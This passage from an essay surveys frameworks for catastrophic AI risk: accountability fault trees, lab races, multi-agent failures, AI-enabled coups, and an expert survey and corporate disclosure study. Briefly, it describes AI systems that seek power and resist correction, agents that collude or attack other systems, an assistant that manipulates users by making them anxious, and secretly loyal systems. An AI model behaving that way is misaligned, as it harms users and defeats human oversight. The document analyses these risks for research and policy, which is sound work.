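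A reader of Critch's post suggested that a flash war might begin even if both sides' AI systems were trying to help. Military leaders might trust the systems because they had performed well at other tasks, and the systems might recommend automatic threats while failing to predict how the other side would respond. The commenter who had stressed the power of a few governments doubted that they would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that predicted the results so badly. The reader replied that competition might push leaders to use AI before testing it properly for war, and that once fighting began, they might think taking back control was more dangerous than letting the systems continue.

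## How this account compares with other analyses of AI catastrophe

Suppose three labs plan to test their new AI agents until September, but each expects the other two to release early, so all three release in March. Power companies start using the agents, and in April a blackout leaves several cities without power for days. Researchers who study AI risk could blame the agents' goals, the labs' management, the race between the labs or interactions among the agents, and each explanation points to a different remedy.

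### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell sort societal-scale harms by who is accountable for them. They adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers start with a failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with a series of tests. Their tree starts with an AI technology that has harmed society, then applies five questions.

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of diffusion of responsibility (Type 1).
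2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected (Type 2).
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was worse than expected (Type 3).
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the harm is a case of wilful indifference (Type 4).
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, the harm is criminal weaponization (Type 5), and if so, it is state weaponization (Type 6).

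| Type | Example from Critch and Russell | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police use the same program to predict arrests. People with bad scores cannot find work, and some turn to theft | Regulation like that for food and drugs, and an institution that oversees how algorithms interact worldwide |
| Bigger than expected | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to leave their jobs or colleges | Systems that limit their own impact and act more cautiously when many copies are running |
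| Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious | Systems that learn what people want, and more attention to whether users benefit |
| Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users, and auditors cannot understand it | Industry standards, audits, and AI whose decisions people can interpret |
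| Criminal weaponization | Criminals adapt software for delivery drones to carry explosives | Software that people cannot take apart to remove its safeguards |
| State weaponization | A state uses armed drones for mass killing | AI tools that help states negotiate and share control of powerful systems |

Diffusion of responsibility (Type 1) comes first because the later questions concern what a system's creators expected or intended, and several developers with different aims may have no common expectation or intention. Critch and Russell point out that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy missed such cases in an earlier taxonomy because he assumed that a system's creators had a single intention. They describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types do not cover everything. Its position does not mean that it is the most common or most dangerous type.

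The tree is exhaustive because every question has only two answers, so every harm has a place in it. This makes it useful for finding kinds of harm that other lists leave out. But a classification can easily be exhaustive without being informative. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. The tree also does not show how likely each type of harm is, and people can still disagree about where a case belongs, especially when the answer depends on what a company's managers privately expected.

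The classification can also overlook the race, as the blackout shows. Suppose one lab's agent caused the blackout alone. That lab is a unified creator that expected its agent to have a large impact. If it knew that releasing the agent early was dangerous, the blackout is a case of wilful indifference. If it thought six months of tests were unnecessary, the impact was worse than expected. Neither category reflects the race, because none of the five questions covers why a lab released its system when it did. The blackout clearly belongs to Type 1 only if it took all three agents to cause it. Critch and Russell also apply Type 1 to harms from technology that nobody is primarily responsible for deploying, which leaves some room to include the race.

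### Other places to look for the cause

According to Critch and Russell, most research on societal-scale risk up to 2023 focused on a single misaligned system. The concern is that money, computing power and staying switched on would help a very capable system achieve almost any goal, so it may try to secure them and resist correction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that whether a capable system seeks power depends on its goals and constraints. The main remedies are better alignment, testing and containment. On this view, investigators would examine what the agent was trying to achieve when it cut the power and caused the blackout.

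*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. These sources can contribute to one another. For example, a company in a race might spend too little on security, so that criminals steal its model and misuse it. The blackout could belong to three of the four categories if the labs raced, tested carelessly and released an agent that ignored its instructions.

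Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, study interactions among the AI agents themselves. They describe three ways a group of agents can fail, which a power grid can illustrate.

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two agents that are both trying to stabilise the grid correct the same fault, and together they overcorrect.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents for rival companies compete for scarce electricity and overload a line.
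- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Agents that sell electricity learn to hold back supply together and raise the price.

Hammond and colleagues add seven factors that can lead to these failures, including private information, feedback loops, errors that spread through a network, and competition that favours agents with undesirable traits. Developers mostly test their systems in isolation, but Hammond and colleagues recommend testing how systems behave together. Unlike Critch and Russell, they do not claim that their factors are exhaustive or mutually exclusive.

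Interaction between AI agents and competition between developers can each occur without the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, so their cooperation, which resembles collusion, did not require a rival lab. Labs can also race to release agents that never affect one another.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) classifies risks by how they unfold. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds as many smaller harms weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. A blackout of a few days could be one of these smaller harms or the final shock, but it would not be a decisive catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their work, is also accumulative.

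Another group of researchers worries most about people who use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that coup leaders have always needed many helpers, some of whom could refuse. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that a developer or intruder builds into a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable AI. Its remedies include audits for secret loyalties and wider access to powerful systems. Under the paper's analysis, the blackout would matter mainly if someone had arranged it or used the emergency to take control.

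| Analysis | Main cause | Where to intervene | The blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers | Each lab's response to its rivals | Common rules, checks on rivals, penalties | The result of a race |
| Critch and Russell's tree | Depends on who created the technology and what they expected | A different remedy for each type | Wilful indifference, worse than expected, or diffusion of responsibility |
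| A single misaligned system | The system's goals | Alignment, testing, containment | Misalignment, if the agent pursued an unintended goal |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | Four sources that can combine | Separate measures for each source | A race, perhaps with organisational failure or a rogue AI |
| Hammond and colleagues | The way AI agents affect one another | Joint tests, secure ways for agents to interact | Miscoordination or conflict, if several agents were involved |
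| Kasirzadeh | Sudden disaster or accumulated damage | Control of advanced AI, and a more resilient society | Part of an accumulative risk |
| Seizures of power | A small group with powerful AI | Audits, shared access, checks on leaders | Relevant if someone exploits it |

Several of these classifications could apply to the same blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to combine them, arguing that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of a safeguard and the loss of any chance to recover each need their own explanation. In the blackout, a flaw in an agent might be the initial failure, and widespread use of similar agents might spread it. The race explains why the safeguard of six months of testing was missing. The cities' dependence on the agents would affect how quickly the cities recovered. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the others, so proving that there was a race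 to release would not show that a blackout could become a permanent catastrophe.

The analyses differ more on priorities. Although both would have wanted the labs to finish their tests, someone who blames the agent's goals would put additional funding into alignment research, while someone who blames the race would fund ways for labs to check one another.

### Is interaction a separate cause?

On one view, competition is dangerous only because it makes misalignment and misuse more likely, and it would be fairly harmless if researchers solved both problems. For example, a race can damage a power grid only if an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. Paul Christiano made a similar objection to the production web, arguing that the scenario requires the companies' AI to be misaligned.

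A calculation shows why it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the race. Suppose each agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a blackout after full testing and a 6 per cent chance after an early release. If the three agents fail independently, the chance of at least one blackout is

- 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, with full testing, and
- 1 − 0.94³, or about 16.9 per cent, after a race.

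Preventing the race would remove about 65 per cent of the risk, and making the agents flawless would remove all of it. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many of the blackouts need both a flaw and an early release. Preventing the race can therefore be the priority even if the race only multiplies the risk from flaws. If nobody knows how to build flawless agents, persuading three labs to wait six months may reduce the risk sooner.

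Interaction is a separate cause if it can do harm even when every system works as its owner intends. Suppose each agent moves its customers' electricity use to the cheapest hour of the night. One agent doing this saves money and harms nobody, but three agents with millions of customers might overload the grid. In a milder example from Critch and Russell, a bot helps one person by persuading them to spend a lunch break in Central Park, but a million copies giving the same advice at once ruin the park for everyone.

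A defender of the multiplier view could reply that a truly aligned agent would foresee the overload and avoid it, since none of its customers wants a blackout. Alignment would help, but the agent would also need to know what the other agents were about to do. Critch and Russell conclude that copies of a system need at least some communication with one another, perhaps through human overseers. When the agents belong to rival labs, that communication requires an agreement between the labs, which alignment does not provide.

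Conflicts of interest are a harder case for the multiplier view. Hammond and colleagues note that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict between users who want different things. Two agents that faithfully serve hostile states could fight a war. If this counted as misuse, the term would cover any harmful use of AI in a dispute, including one in which both sides believed they were defending themselves.

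The multiplier view is more convincing for sudden disasters such as the blackout, where a race causes harm mainly by letting flawed systems into use, than for gradual losses of influence, which aligned systems could also cause.

### Fewer developers or less concentrated power

In most race models, a race with fewer developers is safer. In Gan's scenario of competing labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with three labs and 53 per cent with two. This suggests that governments should encourage labs to merge, or even create a single national project, but fewer people would then control the most powerful systems, one of the conditions that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Most race models leave this danger out because they count any safe victory as a success, whoever wins.

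Including the risk that someone uses AI to seize lasting power can change the result. Let *q* be the chance of such a seizure if there is no other catastrophe, and suppose the two outcomes would be equally bad. In Gan's scenario, the chance of avoiding the other catastrophe is 25 per cent with three labs and 47 per cent with two. If *q* is 10 per cent with three labs, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5 per cent. With two labs it is 0.47 × (1 − *q*). Going from three labs to two therefore reduces the total danger unless it raises *q* above about 52 per cent.

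The answer is very different if races are less dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is only 5 per cent with three labs and 3 per cent with two. A merger would then do harm if it raised *q* from 10 per cent to anything above 12 per cent. People who disagree about mergers may therefore agree about the danger of a coup and disagree only about the danger of a race.

The number of developers is also a poor measure of how widely power is spread. Three labs that depend on the same government may constrain its leaders less than one project that several countries control together. A leader who wanted AI without safeguards might benefit from several suppliers, because one of them might agree to what the others refused. A race with many entrants can also end in a monopoly if the winner's lead keeps growing.

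Hadshar and Davidson (2024) considered a merger of this kind in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate power. They also doubted that it would slow development much, since a single Western project could still race against China. The second objection is weaker for an international project, but such a project would have no outside rival to restrain it.

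A limit on speed avoids part of the trade-off because it can slow a race without reducing the number of labs. In Gan's model, a common rule for three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than going from three labs to two. But someone has to enforce the rule, and an agency that could inspect and stop every frontier lab would itself have considerable power. The power could be divided, with one body measuring capabilities, another deciding on penalties, and courts reviewing both. This would make a seizure of power harder, but it could also slow the response to a lab that broke the rule.

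### How experts weigh the risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate the severity of 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

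For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. Experts first assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, then repeated the exercise assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts.

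| Risk | Average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" meant races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely. Experts considered these races about as dangerous as misalignment or concentrated power. The exact order means little because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for centralised power. Experts put governance failure, in which rules and oversight do not keep pace with AI, at about 14 per cent without new measures.

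With pragmatic measures, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, but the estimate for centralised power falls by only about two fifths. This could be a reason to worry more about concentrated power when addressing one risk conflicts with addressing the other. But Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. For example, an expert who assumed that governments would coordinate was already assuming that much of the race would not happen.

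The estimates also overlap. A race usually causes harm through something else, such as a cyberattack or a misaligned system, so experts may have counted the same disaster under several headings. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up the figures would not give it. We therefore cannot tell from the survey whether a race is a separate cause of catastrophe or a multiplier of other risks.

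Other limits affect how far to trust the numbers:

- The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.
- People who are worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Of 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through other routes, including a public form.
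- Experts rated only the risks they said they knew well. Just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, compared with 155 in governance failure.
- About 79 per cent of the experts were from Europe or North America, which matters for judgements about a race that involves China.
- The examples of catastrophic harm are not equally bad. A loss of $100 billion is far less serious than a lasting global dictatorship, yet both count as catastrophic.

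The threshold is also far below human extinction, so these figures are not comparable with most estimates of existential risk. Forecasting tournaments with much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The panel is not fully independent of the theory either. Many of the study's co-authors served on it, and the co-authors include The Anh Han, who helped build several of the race models, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about the race between the United States and China.

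Experts also rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to the risks, and gave most responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken developers and regulators at the same time, which is an argument against relying on regulators as a backup for developers.

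### What large companies disclose

Many of the same researchers then examined whether large companies mention these risks in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 annual reports and other documents in early 2026 and used a language model to search them for statements about the same 24 risks, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

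Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The most commonly acknowledged risk was discrimination (41 companies), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35). None of the 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics or the centralisation of power. In the random sample, one company acknowledged competitive dynamics and none acknowledged the centralisation of power. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it.

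Developers did little better on the risks closest to their own work. Of the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, but none acknowledged that a race could lead to unsafe releases.

Managers may recognize the danger even if their companies' public documents don't mention it. Annual reports are mainly for investors, who want to know what could hurt the company. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to markets, institutions and the public. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit and a cyberattack can stop a company's work, but the harm from a race falls largely on others. A company that admitted to rushing would give future plaintiffs useful evidence. The externality that discourages spending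 on safety may therefore also discourage disclosure.

The sample also leaves out some of the most important companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not publicly listed when the researchers chose it. OpenAI has been more open about competition in its Preparedness Framework, as has Anthropic in its later prospectus.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that every large company report on a common set of AI risks, and on further risks that depend on its sector and its role in AI. They also want companies to link each safety measure to the risk it addresses. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure, but they rarely said which risk it was for. To report on competitive dynamics, a developer could publish its planned testing period before each release and explain any decision to shorten it. Rivals and regulators would learn more from this than from a general statement that races are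 dangerous.
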